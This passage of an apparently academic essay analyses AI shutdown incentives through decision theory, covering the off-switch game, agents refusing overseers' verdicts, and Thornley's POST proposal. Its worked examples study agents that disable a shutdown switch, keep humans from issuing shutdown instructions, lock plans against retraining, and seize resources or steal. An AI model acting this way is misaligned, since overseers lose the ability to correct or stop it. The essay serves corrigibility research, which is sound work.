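- A sophisticated agent predicts the change and plans around it, so it never starts. Robert Strotz, who introduced this approach in 1956, described it as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.
- A resolute agent makes the plan it likes best and keeps to it. It starts and then stops, although by then it would rather continue.

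In the rank-dependent example, suppose someone offers at the outset to remove the sure option for a fee of 0.5 units, or to replace the whole prospect with a certain 13.5 units:

| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prospect at the outset | 14 | 13.33 | 14 |
| Pays 0.5 to remove the sure option? | No | Yes | No |
| Takes 13.5 instead of the prospect? | No | Yes | No |
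| Choice on arrival if both options remain | Sure 40 | Sure 40 | Gamble |

The naive agent is at least as willing to acquire options as an expected utility maximizer. If its menu contained only the sure 40, it would give up as much as 0.67 units to add the gamble, and then not choose it.

The sophisticated agent turns down a free option if it expects to use it in a way it now opposes, but it has little reason to turn down resources in general. With linear utility, an extra unit in every outcome doesn't change its later choice, so it wants the unit as much as any other agent does. It avoids only resources that would give it a choice it doesn't trust itself to make, such as a reserve that would let it back out of a risk it had planned to take.

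The resolute agent compares whole plans, so a new option only adds to the plans it can choose from. It therefore values extra options just as an expected utility maximizer does. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Mark Machina had reached the same behaviour by a different route in 1989. His agent's later preferences still take account of risks it has already run. On arrival, it still counts the 0.5 chance that it would have got nothing, so it compares 14 with 13.33 and still wants to gamble. Because it never comes to prefer the sure option, it doesn't need resolve to follow its plan.

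Resolute agents don't meet the backward induction condition in Thornley's first theorem, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But the dominance argument for preventing a shutdown when doing so requires no sacrifice still applies to their plans.

Resoluteness can also remove much of a rank-dependent agent's caution. Johanna Thoma argues this in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, using an example from Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such flips. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility would make the same choices, because it values one flip at −$25 and a hundred at about $4,005. It would accept any series of three or more. But people face risky choices all their lives, and a resolute agent that considers them together will approve of nearly the same plans as an expected utility maximizer. Thoma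 concludes that Buchak's theory either gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory or makes an agent's choices depend on how many decisions it considers at once.

In the gamble case, an agent with r(p) = p² keeps its 40 units if it faces the choice once. If it faces eight or more independent copies and adds up the results, it prefers trying to seize more every time to never trying. In the protection case, the agent would need to face roughly thirty independent copies before leaving the switch alone became the better plan. Independence is much less plausible there, because one shutdown usually ends all the agent's projects together. A long horizon may therefore make a resolute agent more willing to try to seize resources without making it more willing to leave the switch alone.

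### When maxmin agents avoid reversals

Ambiguity aversion can also cause reversals. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) gives an example with an urn like Ellsberg's, which holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green. Someone draws a ball. A maxmin agent can take a safe option, which pays 1 if the ball is green and 0.5 otherwise, or it can wait. If it waits, it still gets 1 if the ball is green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and then bets on amber or blue to win 1.

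At first, planning to bet on blue is worth 2/3, because the agent then wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the urn contains. Planning to bet on amber has a worst case of 1/3. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, amber has at least a 1/3 chance, while blue might have no chance, so it bets on amber. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the safe option, which has a worst case of 1/2. It would give up to 1/6 to bind itself to bet on blue. Siniscalchi notes that in other problems such an agent may pay to avoid information.

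In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) identified the condition under which maxmin agents avoid these reversals. They call a set of probability functions rectangular if combining one function's chances for the next observation with any other functions' chances for what follows always gives a function in the set. They prove that an agent using the maxmin rule at every stage never reverses its plans if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each function in the set by Bayes' rule. Such an agent can work backwards from its last choice, as an expected utility maximizer does, so a free option never makes it worse off.

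Rectangularity depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose an urn gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, with green making up the rest. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the set is already rectangular. If it first learns whether the ball is green, making the set rectangular requires enlarging it. The enlarged set gives red a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.56, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. A bet on blue or green then has a worst case of 0.44, while a bet on red or green has a worst case of 0.5. The agent no longer reverses its plans, but it has lost the preference that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is a problem in this case, but find it natural when an agent forms its beliefs one step at a time.

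An agent's set of probability functions for what its overseers will do may or may not be rectangular. It is rectangular if the agent thinks the chance of shutdown each month lies between 0.1 and 0.6, whatever happened before. Suppose instead the agent thinks its overseers are either always restrained, with a 0.1 chance of shutdown each month, or always quick to act, with a 0.6 chance. The set then isn't rectangular, because it contains no function with a chance of 0.1 this month and 0.6 next month. Adding such functions would prevent reversals, but the agent would be planning for a change in its overseers that it doesn't expect.

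Infra-Bayesian agents don't need rectangularity, because the way they update already keeps them to their original plans. For the smooth model of ambiguity, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found a condition similar to rectangularity, but it holds in fewer situations than one might expect.

### Agents that dislike being undecided

An agent may also want a smaller menu because it expects to have trouble choosing. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2012) describes an agent that is unsure of its future preferences and expects to still be unsure when it has to choose. It ignores any option that is worse than some other option whatever its preferences turn out to be. It fears picking whichever of the remaining options will turn out worst.

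For example, suppose the agent has two possible utility functions, which it considers equally likely. Option A is worth 10 under the first and 4 under the second, option B is worth 4 and 10, and option D is worth 11 under both. The table compares this agent with one like Kreps's, which expects to learn its preferences before it chooses:

| Menu | Learns its preferences first | Stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
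| A | 7 | 7 |
| A and B | 10 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 11 | 11 |

Adding B to A raises the menu's value by 3 for the first agent and lowers it by 3 for the second. Both welcome D, which leaves them nothing to be undecided about. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, draw the same distinction: an agent that can't compare two options has a reason to keep both open if it expects to be able to compare them in time, and may have a reason to avoid having both if it doesn't. They also distinguish aversion to indecision from temptation. A tempted agent prefers having only the better option to having both, while an undecided agent prefers having either one alone to having both.

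Incomplete preferences alone don't imply aversion to indecision. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent that leaves its options open whenever it is in doubt. They find that, under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecision makes this agent always prefer flexibility.

An agent that dislikes indecision may still want resources. If extra resources add 2 to the value of both A and B under each utility function, the value of the menu of A and B rises from 4 to 6. But if those resources also make possible a third option worth 14 under the first function and 1 under the second, the menu is worth 3.5, less than the original 4. This agent wants its existing options improved but is wary of new ones. Arguments for instrumental convergence often do not separate these two effects of resources.

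### Whether binding itself makes an agent safer

It may seem reassuring that an agent would give up options voluntarily. Whether it is depends on which options the agent wants to give up. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p/(2 − p) has a 0.3 chance of reaching the gamble case, or a 0.3 chance of reaching the protection case, and otherwise gets nothing:

| Case | Preferred plan beforehand | Preferred choice on arrival |
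|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Try to seize more (8.11 against 7.06) | Keep its 40 units (40 against 33.33) |
| Protection | Leave the switch alone (10.80 against 10.59) | Disable the switch (60 against 48.15) |

When p is small, r(p) is close to p/2, so the agent ranks plans for unlikely situations approximately by their expected resources. So beforehand, it makes the same choice as the risk-neutral agent in both cases. In the protection case, a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.21 units for a switch it couldn't disable. In the gamble case, it would give up as much as 1.05 units to commit itself to a seizure it would otherwise be too cautious to attempt.

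The commitment that developers would welcome is also hard to enforce, because it must hold against an agent that later wants to undo it, even if the agent accepted it willingly. Once the agent reaches the protection case, it would give up almost 12 units to regain the ability to disable the switch, more than fifty times what it would have given up earlier to lose that ability.

Someone can bind themselves by signing a contract or by delegating the choice to another agent or a machine, as Siniscalchi mentions. Developers could supply a tamper-proof switch for free and refuse to help with the seizure, but an agent that can build a machine or a successor to carry out its plan doesn't need their help. Building either takes resources that the agent must have before its preferences change, so wanting to bind itself can be another reason to acquire power early.

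Binding can also interfere with human correction. A device that protects a plan from the agent's later preferences may also protect it from retraining, and an agent that expects retraining has a similar reason to want that protection. A resolute agent needs no device, but if it keeps to its plan after its preferences change, it might also do so after its developers change them. It can still respond to new information, and its plan can specify in advance that it will stop when asked. A tamper-proof switch is safer than a locked plan because it removes the agent's option to tamper with the switch while leaving humans free to change their minds.

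## Deferring to a human who can switch the agent off

A tamper-proof switch is necessary only if the agent would otherwise want to tamper with it. Some AI researchers hope to remove that motive by giving the agent the goal of satisfying a person's preferences but leaving it unsure what those preferences are. The agent would then have a reason to keep the off switch working, because a person who uses it is probably preventing a mistake.

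### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this idea with a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, which bypasses the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

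Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, illustrates it with a hotel booking. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks an expensive hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves a hotel worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she rejects it, for a value of 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

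In general, if the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two choices by

Δ = min {E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

In the hotel example, this is the smaller of 18 and 8. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. But it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob would book without asking if the question took more than 0.5 units' worth of Alice's time.

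The human's decision must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth something between acting and switching off, so it could never beat both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the analysis to a human who sometimes makes mistakes, with the robot's belief about U following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows the action, π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if it is uncertain enough, and her choices track her interests closely enough, to outweigh the expected loss from random interference. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool does not meet this condition, because the car is nearly certain what to do and would learn almost nothing from the toddler's use of a switch.

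Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that uncertain would be of little use. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how an agent can get information and how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

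### Good's theorem and its assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can learn which of several findings E is true before it chooses an option f. Good proved that

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

where the sum covers all the possible findings and each maximum covers all the options. The agent could always ignore the finding and do what it would have done anyway, so free information never lowers its expected utility. Neth sets out what the theorem requires:

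- Learning is free, and changes neither the agent's options nor its utility function.
- The agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will still do so after learning.
- It is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
- Exactly one of the possible findings is true, and the agent learns which.
- The agent's choice is not correlated with the state of the world.
- Its probabilities add up in the usual way even over infinitely many possibilities.

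The simplest version of the off-switch game needs much less than this. If Alice knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her, asking is at least as good as either alternative whatever the truth is:

| Rob's choice | Alice would like the hotel | Alice would dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | U (positive) | U (negative) |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | U (positive) | 0 |

Asking dominates booking, so rank-dependent and maxmin agents never prefer booking either. Dominance favours keeping the switch here, because Alice uses it only when continuing would be worse. In the protection case, dominance favoured disabling the switch when the agent lost nothing by doing so. Good's assumptions start to matter when Alice's answer leaves Rob unsure whether the hotel is a good idea.

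### Cautious agents that would rather not ask

Neth argues that developers may want AI agents to share people's aversion to risk or ambiguity, but that such agents can have a reason to refuse free information. According to Buchak, the reason is that the information might be misleading, and this risk matters more to an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

Suppose an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth 0, while stopping is worth 40. The human's verdict is wrong 20 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. A rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² values acting at once at 0.8² × 100 = 64. If it asks, there is a 32 per cent chance that the human rejects the action. The action would then have only an even chance of being good, so the agent would value it at 25 and stop. Asking therefore leads to 0 with probability 0.04, 40 with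 probability 0.32 and 100 with probability 0.64, which is worth

0.96² × 40 + 0.64² × 60 = 61.4

So the agent acts without asking, and would give up as much as 2.6 units to avoid hearing the verdict. It still wouldn't ask if it evaluated the lottery stage by stage, because asking would then be worth about 62.5. An expected utility maximizer has no reason to avoid the verdict. It would act even after a rejection, because a 50% chance of 100 is worth more to it than 40.

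A signal can make a maxmin agent less certain about an outcome, whatever the signal turns out to be. Suppose the agent can either stop and receive 40 units, or take a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Event Y is independent of the coin, and its probability y could be anything from 0 to 1. Before choosing, the agent gets a free signal showing whether "heads" and "Y" are both true or both false ("same"), or only one is true ("different"). The two signals are equally likely whatever y is, because the probability of "same" is 0.5y + 0.5(1 − y) = 0.5. The chance of heads becomes 0.5y/0.5 = y after "same" and 1 − y after "different", so in either case it could be anything from 0 to 1.

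| What the agent has learned | Chance of heads | Worst-case value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50 | Bet |
| "Same" | 0 to 1 | 0 | Stop, for 40 |
| "Different" | 0 to 1 | 0 | Stop, for 40 |

The range of probabilities widens whichever signal arrives, which philosophers and statisticians call dilation. If the agent expects to stop after either signal, it would give up to 10 units to avoid learning the signal. Yet under each probability function in its set, taken alone, the signal has a value of zero or more. For example, an agent that was sure y was 0.9 would bet after "same", stop after "different", and expect 65 units.

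An overseer's verdict can have the same structure. Let heads mean that the agent's project is good, and let Y mean that the overseer judges it correctly. "Same" then means that the overseer approves, since it approves a good project when right and a bad one when wrong. An agent that has no idea how reliable the overseer is will go ahead without asking, to avoid an answer that would make it stop. It has reason to ask only if it is sure that the overseer is right more than 60 per cent of the time. A good track record might make it sure, unless belief inertia prevents it from learning from that record.

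### Replies to the refusal of information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein see Ellsberg's preferences as a misapplied habit, and they criticize theories of ambiguity aversion for allowing agents to refuse free information. Buchak, however, accepts that a risk-avoidant agent can sometimes rationally refuse it.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) takes a position between these. It shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories, and that the result depends on how an agent handles a sequence of choices. Bradley and Steele favour theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that oblige it to. An agent that prefers an option only when every probability function favours it is permitted, but not obliged, to avoid free evidence. In the coin example, a plan to bet only after "same" has an expected value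 between 20 and 70, against 50 for betting without the signal, so the agent may listen or not. Leaving the choice open may be enough to defend imprecise beliefs as rational, but developers want an agent that will ask.

A resolute maxmin agent also has no reason to avoid the signal. It can plan to bet regardless of the signal, which is worth 50, and keep to the plan, but it then ignores what its overseer tells it. Making the agent's set of probabilities rectangular also removes the reason to avoid the signal, but the agent loses the knowledge that the coin is fair. The enlarged set allows any chance of heads from the beginning, so the agent stops with or without the signal.

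### Misleading answers

Neth's other objections apply to expected utility maximizers too. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or be mistaken about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring loses ε times the average size of U, ignoring its sign. Rob then asks only if ε is below Δ/E|U|:

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Value of booking | Value of asking if Alice is never wrong | Error rate above which Rob doesn't ask |
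|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

The same calculation applies if Alice is reliable but Rob might update on her answer in the wrong direction. Neth points out that updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general and that any physical system can malfunction, so an advanced agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. However small that probability is, there is some situation in which refusing free information maximizes expected utility.

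Good's theorem still holds when Alice's answers may be misleading, but it no longer supports deference. With an error rate of 2 per cent in the second row, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob books regardless of what Alice says. The theorem guarantees only that Rob has no reason to avoid listening, not that he will act on her refusal.

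One could reply that an agent shouldn't defer to someone who is likely to be wrong. *The Veto Variable* cites Smitha Milli and colleagues' finding that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational human better by inferring their preferences than by obeying literally. Neth agrees that Rob may be acting rationally, but only if his initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs about those values is probably just as hard. In a case adapted from Russell, Rob is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and he carries it out without asking.

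I think this shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but uncertainty can still be a useful safeguard. With the broader belief about the hotel, Rob would still ask Alice even if she were wrong a quarter of the time. The danger is greatest when an agent is confident and mistaken, especially if its action can't be reversed.

### When the agent and the human know different things

An agent may also have good reason not to defer to a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

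| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. A more cautious AI might switch itself off instead of running legacy code or asking. If the human keeps to the same policy and the AI has the risk function r(p) = p³, it values running legacy code at −0.5 and waiting at −0.875, both worse than switching itself off.

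Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human's information makes its own redundant, and never needs to defer if its information makes the human's redundant. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the human the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then runs one type of code without asking. In another example, the AI goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it is allowed to send one more kind of message.

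These policies are the best ones for the payoff the human and the AI share, so they are a safety problem mainly if that payoff leaves out something the human cares about. The model also assumes a single decision and free human feedback. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their examples arise in practice.

An AI may also fail to ask because it expects the human to trust it anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects that a shelf will collapse if it picks up an item. Going ahead would be worth −840. Its supervisor can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3. She therefore expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead. If they had agreed to treat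 a request for oversight as a warning, she would have stopped it.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to seek approval, rather than deferring because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Its deference therefore need not fade as it learns the human's preferences, but is only as reliable as the training.

### Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority

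Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version of the game in which the human first sends the robot examples of her preferences, and the robot uses them to learn a probability distribution over her utility function. They prove that if she chooses rationally, an uncertain robot always does best by deferring. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never defers. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

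Their case for incomplete preferences concerns how developers collect these examples. People who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find the answers incomparable. They may then pick differently each time and so look irrational to the robot. If they can instead report that they find neither answer better, and the robot represents their preferences with several utility functions, then deferring to them is again never dominated. Forced choices can therefore weaken the robot's incentive to defer, but it doesn't follow that safety requires incomplete preferences. By their own result, a robot that is uncertain enough may still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes.

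For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the agent four options:

- Comply: follow the human's instruction to shut down or to stay on.
- Block: stay on.
- Cause: shut down.
- Defer: let the human choose among the other three.

They then impose three conditions. If the human has asked for shutdown, blocking it must always be worse than another option. If she hasn't, causing a shutdown must always be worse than another option. Finally, preferences about the task must be independent of preferences about shutdown, and vice versa.

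The third condition implies that utility is the sum of a part for shutdown and a part for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first two conditions can then both hold only if the value of shutting down depends on what the human has asked for. One solution is to give the agent a fixed bonus for following the instruction, larger than anything it could gain on the task by disobeying. But the bonus may have to grow with the number of tasks. If the agent could gain 10 units per task by disobeying, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks but not for three.

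Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank outcomes first by whether the agent followed the instruction and only then by how well it did its tasks. Such preferences are non-Archimedean and violate the continuity axiom of expected utility, because no number of gains on the tasks can make up for one act of disobedience. They prove that this ranking satisfies their conditions, but their argument that it is necessary depends on the number of tasks being unlimited. With a known limit, a large enough bonus for following the instruction would outweigh any possible gains on the tasks.

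Absolute priority is also hard to combine with uncertainty. They note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They expect shutdown to be easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. But if the shutdown mechanism might fail, the agent would give up any amount of performance on its task to make failure slightly less likely. That could give it a nearly unlimited use for resources.

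They reply to Neth that a robot can model human mistakes and update approximately, and that people have no incentive to lie to an assistant that shares their goals. These replies don't restore the guarantee that the robot will defer. Under their own theorem, when the human makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether the robot defers depends on the numbers, as Neth argues. They leave for future work the problem that Garber and colleagues raise.

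Another gap is that the agent chooses after the human has already given or withheld the instruction. An agent could therefore obey every shutdown instruction and still try to keep the human from giving one. Thornley's first theorem covers this kind of manipulation. Suppose the agent in the protection case always obeys, values obedience equally whatever the instruction, and can spend 40 units to ensure that nobody asks it to shut down. Both options involve perfect obedience, so the agent chooses based on its task, as it would have without the rule. A risk-neutral agent leaves the humans alone, while an agent with r(p) = p² spends the 40 units.

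## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes that developers train agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that the agents have no reason to spend resources on preventing or delaying a shutdown instruction. He intends this as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals. Even an agent that cared only about paperclips would then let people switch it off.

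He calls the condition POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from an agent's start to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths.

### Preference as reliable choice

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, without making any claim about what goes on inside the agent. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them.

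On this definition, POST makes an agent's preferences incomplete. Take three trajectories of a paperclip-making agent: a short one with 10 paperclips, a long one with 10 and a long one with 50. The agent reliably chooses 50 paperclips over 10 when both trajectories are long, but picks at random between the short trajectory and either long one. If it were indifferent between the short trajectory and the long one with 10, it would reliably choose the long one with 50 over the short one. It picks at random instead, so it has a preference gap between the short trajectory and the long one with 10.

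A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. It would pick at random between a short trajectory with one paperclip and a long one with a billion. By contrast, someone with no preference between joining the military and joining the priesthood would probably choose one if its salary rose enough.

This may suggest that a POST agent would choose at random between allowing and resisting a shutdown. Thornley replies that an agent in the real world chooses between lotteries over trajectories, and can have reliable preferences between these lotteries.

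### From trajectories to lotteries

Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. Suppose the chance of early shutdown is 1 per cent if the agent resists and 99 per cent if it doesn't. The agent could stop early or late in either case, so resisting and not resisting are same-length lotteries.

Thornley argues that all of a competent agent's choices will have this form. Suppose an agent gave some length a probability of zero after a certain action. If it updated by Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise that probability. It would also accept a bet that took everything it had if that length occurred and paid nothing otherwise.

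The next step is to extend POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length ones. Developers could train agents to meet this condition directly. It also follows from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
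- Non-arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, there is some threshold below 1 such that it prefers one option to another whenever the first gives a better trajectory with at least that probability and a worse one in no state.

When two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST and negative dominance together imply that the agent has no preference between them. Under negative dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some trajectory in the first to some trajectory in the second, and POST rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

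Lotteries with some lengths in common need the other two conditions. Thornley's proof uses three equally likely states and six options, each of which earns some money over a short or a long trajectory:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
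| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers A's trajectory to B's in states 1 and 2 and has no preference in state 3, where the lengths differ. Likewise, B is better than C in two states and worse in none, and so on down the table to F, which is better than A in two states and worse in none. If a probability of 2/3 were enough for a preference, the agent's preferences would form a cycle, which acyclicity forbids. With more states and options, one can build a similar cycle for any threshold below 1. So the agent has no preferences between lotteries that only partly overlap.

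Non-arbitrariness is the least certain of the three conditions, because training could leave an agent with a few preferences that follow no general pattern. Training the agent directly on lotteries would make the derivation unnecessary.

### Refusing to pay for a change in length

The argument now needs the condition that an agent with no preference between several lotteries won't make a sacrifice to make some of them more likely. Suppose an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours keeps the dollar. Thornley expects training to teach agents to behave the same way. An assistant that bribed a barista to hand it the right-hand of two identical cups of coffee would waste its user's money, and its trainers would correct it.

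Together with the extension of POST to lotteries, this implies a condition called Neutrality. Let X and Y be same-length lotteries. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y at every possible length, and better at one or more, it reliably chooses X. The probabilities of the lengths don't affect this choice, so the agent won't accept a worse result at any length just to make another length more likely.

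With two more assumptions, Neutrality implies that the agent allows shutdown. The first, maximality, covers choices among more than two options. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of allowing it that it finds at least as good at every length and better at one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

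### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one is better if the agent runs briefly and the other is better if it runs for longer. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or add $3 later if it is still running. Waiting is better unless the agent is shut down first. An agent that couldn't settle such choices would invest money badly.

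Neutrality+ settles them. Write Xₗ for lottery X given that the trajectory has length l, and uₗ for the agent's utility function over lotteries of that length. For same-length lotteries with a finite number of possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

where each sum covers all the possible lengths. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. In the example, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

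Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality and four more conditions:

- At each length, the agent's preferences obey the four axioms of expected utility, so the functions uₗ exist.
- The agent's indifferences put these functions on a common scale. For example, trainers can make it indifferent between two coin flips, one between a short trajectory with $1 and a long one with $0, the other between a short trajectory with $0 and a long one with $1. A dollar then counts equally at both lengths.
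- Its preferences are transitive.
- Its preferences obey a weak form of independence. If two lotteries give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery, in the same proportion.

The proof moves utility between lengths. Suppose X has a higher total than Y but is worse at some length. Take a lottery that is slightly worse than X, still has a higher total than Y, and gives every length the same probability. Then move small amounts of utility from lengths where this lottery is better than Y to lengths where it is worse. The common scale and weak independence make the agent indifferent to each move. Since the total is higher than Y's, the moves end in a lottery that is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers that lottery to Y, and by transitivity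 it prefers X to Y.

The resulting agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. It can still have accurate beliefs about its influence, so POST differs from proposals that give an agent a false belief that shutdown is impossible. Trainers can also choose the odds it acts on. If they make a dollar at the short length count half as much as a dollar at the long one, the agent acts as if the short length were half as likely.

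### The gamble case and the protection case

In the protection case, suppose now that disabling the switch leaves a 1 per cent chance of shutdown. If it made shutdown impossible, that option would have only the long length. The two options' lengths would then overlap only partly, and the agent would choose between them at random. As before, a shutdown leaves the agent with nothing. Utility equals resources at both lengths, and a unit counts equally at each.

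The table adds two versions of the gamble case. In one, the agent's choice doesn't affect how long it runs. In the other, a failed seizure leads to shutdown, while keeping the 40 units carries a 1 per cent chance of shutdown.

| Case | Option | Expected resources if shut down early | Expected resources otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Leave the switch alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
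| Protection | Disable the switch | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Gamble, length unaffected | Keep what it has | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Gamble, length unaffected | Try to seize more | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gamble, failure means shutdown | Keep what it has | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Gamble, failure means shutdown | Try to seize more | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the protection case, the agent leaves the switch alone, because disabling it only lowers the payoff at the longer length. It would do the same if the chance of shutdown were 99 per cent, or if disabling the switch took only one unit. A risk-neutral expected utility maximizer would disable the switch in both situations.

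In the gamble case, however, the agent tries to seize more, because it then expects 50 units instead of 40 for either run length. POST therefore removes the usual reason to give something up to avoid shutdown, but leaves the reason to acquire resources.

The threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent from the seizure either. If failure means shutdown, trying is better when the run is long and no worse when it is short, so the agent tries no matter how small its chance of success. A risk-neutral expected utility maximizer would try only if its chance of success were at least about 40 per cent.

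Thornley gives a similar example, in which an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 by working legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down first. Working leaves a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, and stealing a 99 per cent chance. A POST agent steals, because stealing yields $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down early and $102 rather than $101 if it isn't. The user's expected gain is then $3, compared with $100 if the agent had worked.

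He replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about the law as well as money, and keep correcting it until it behaves well, so developers would need to get only POST right on the first attempt. This is a good answer if the agent steals $2, but retraining doesn't undo a seizure that does lasting damage before anyone stops it.

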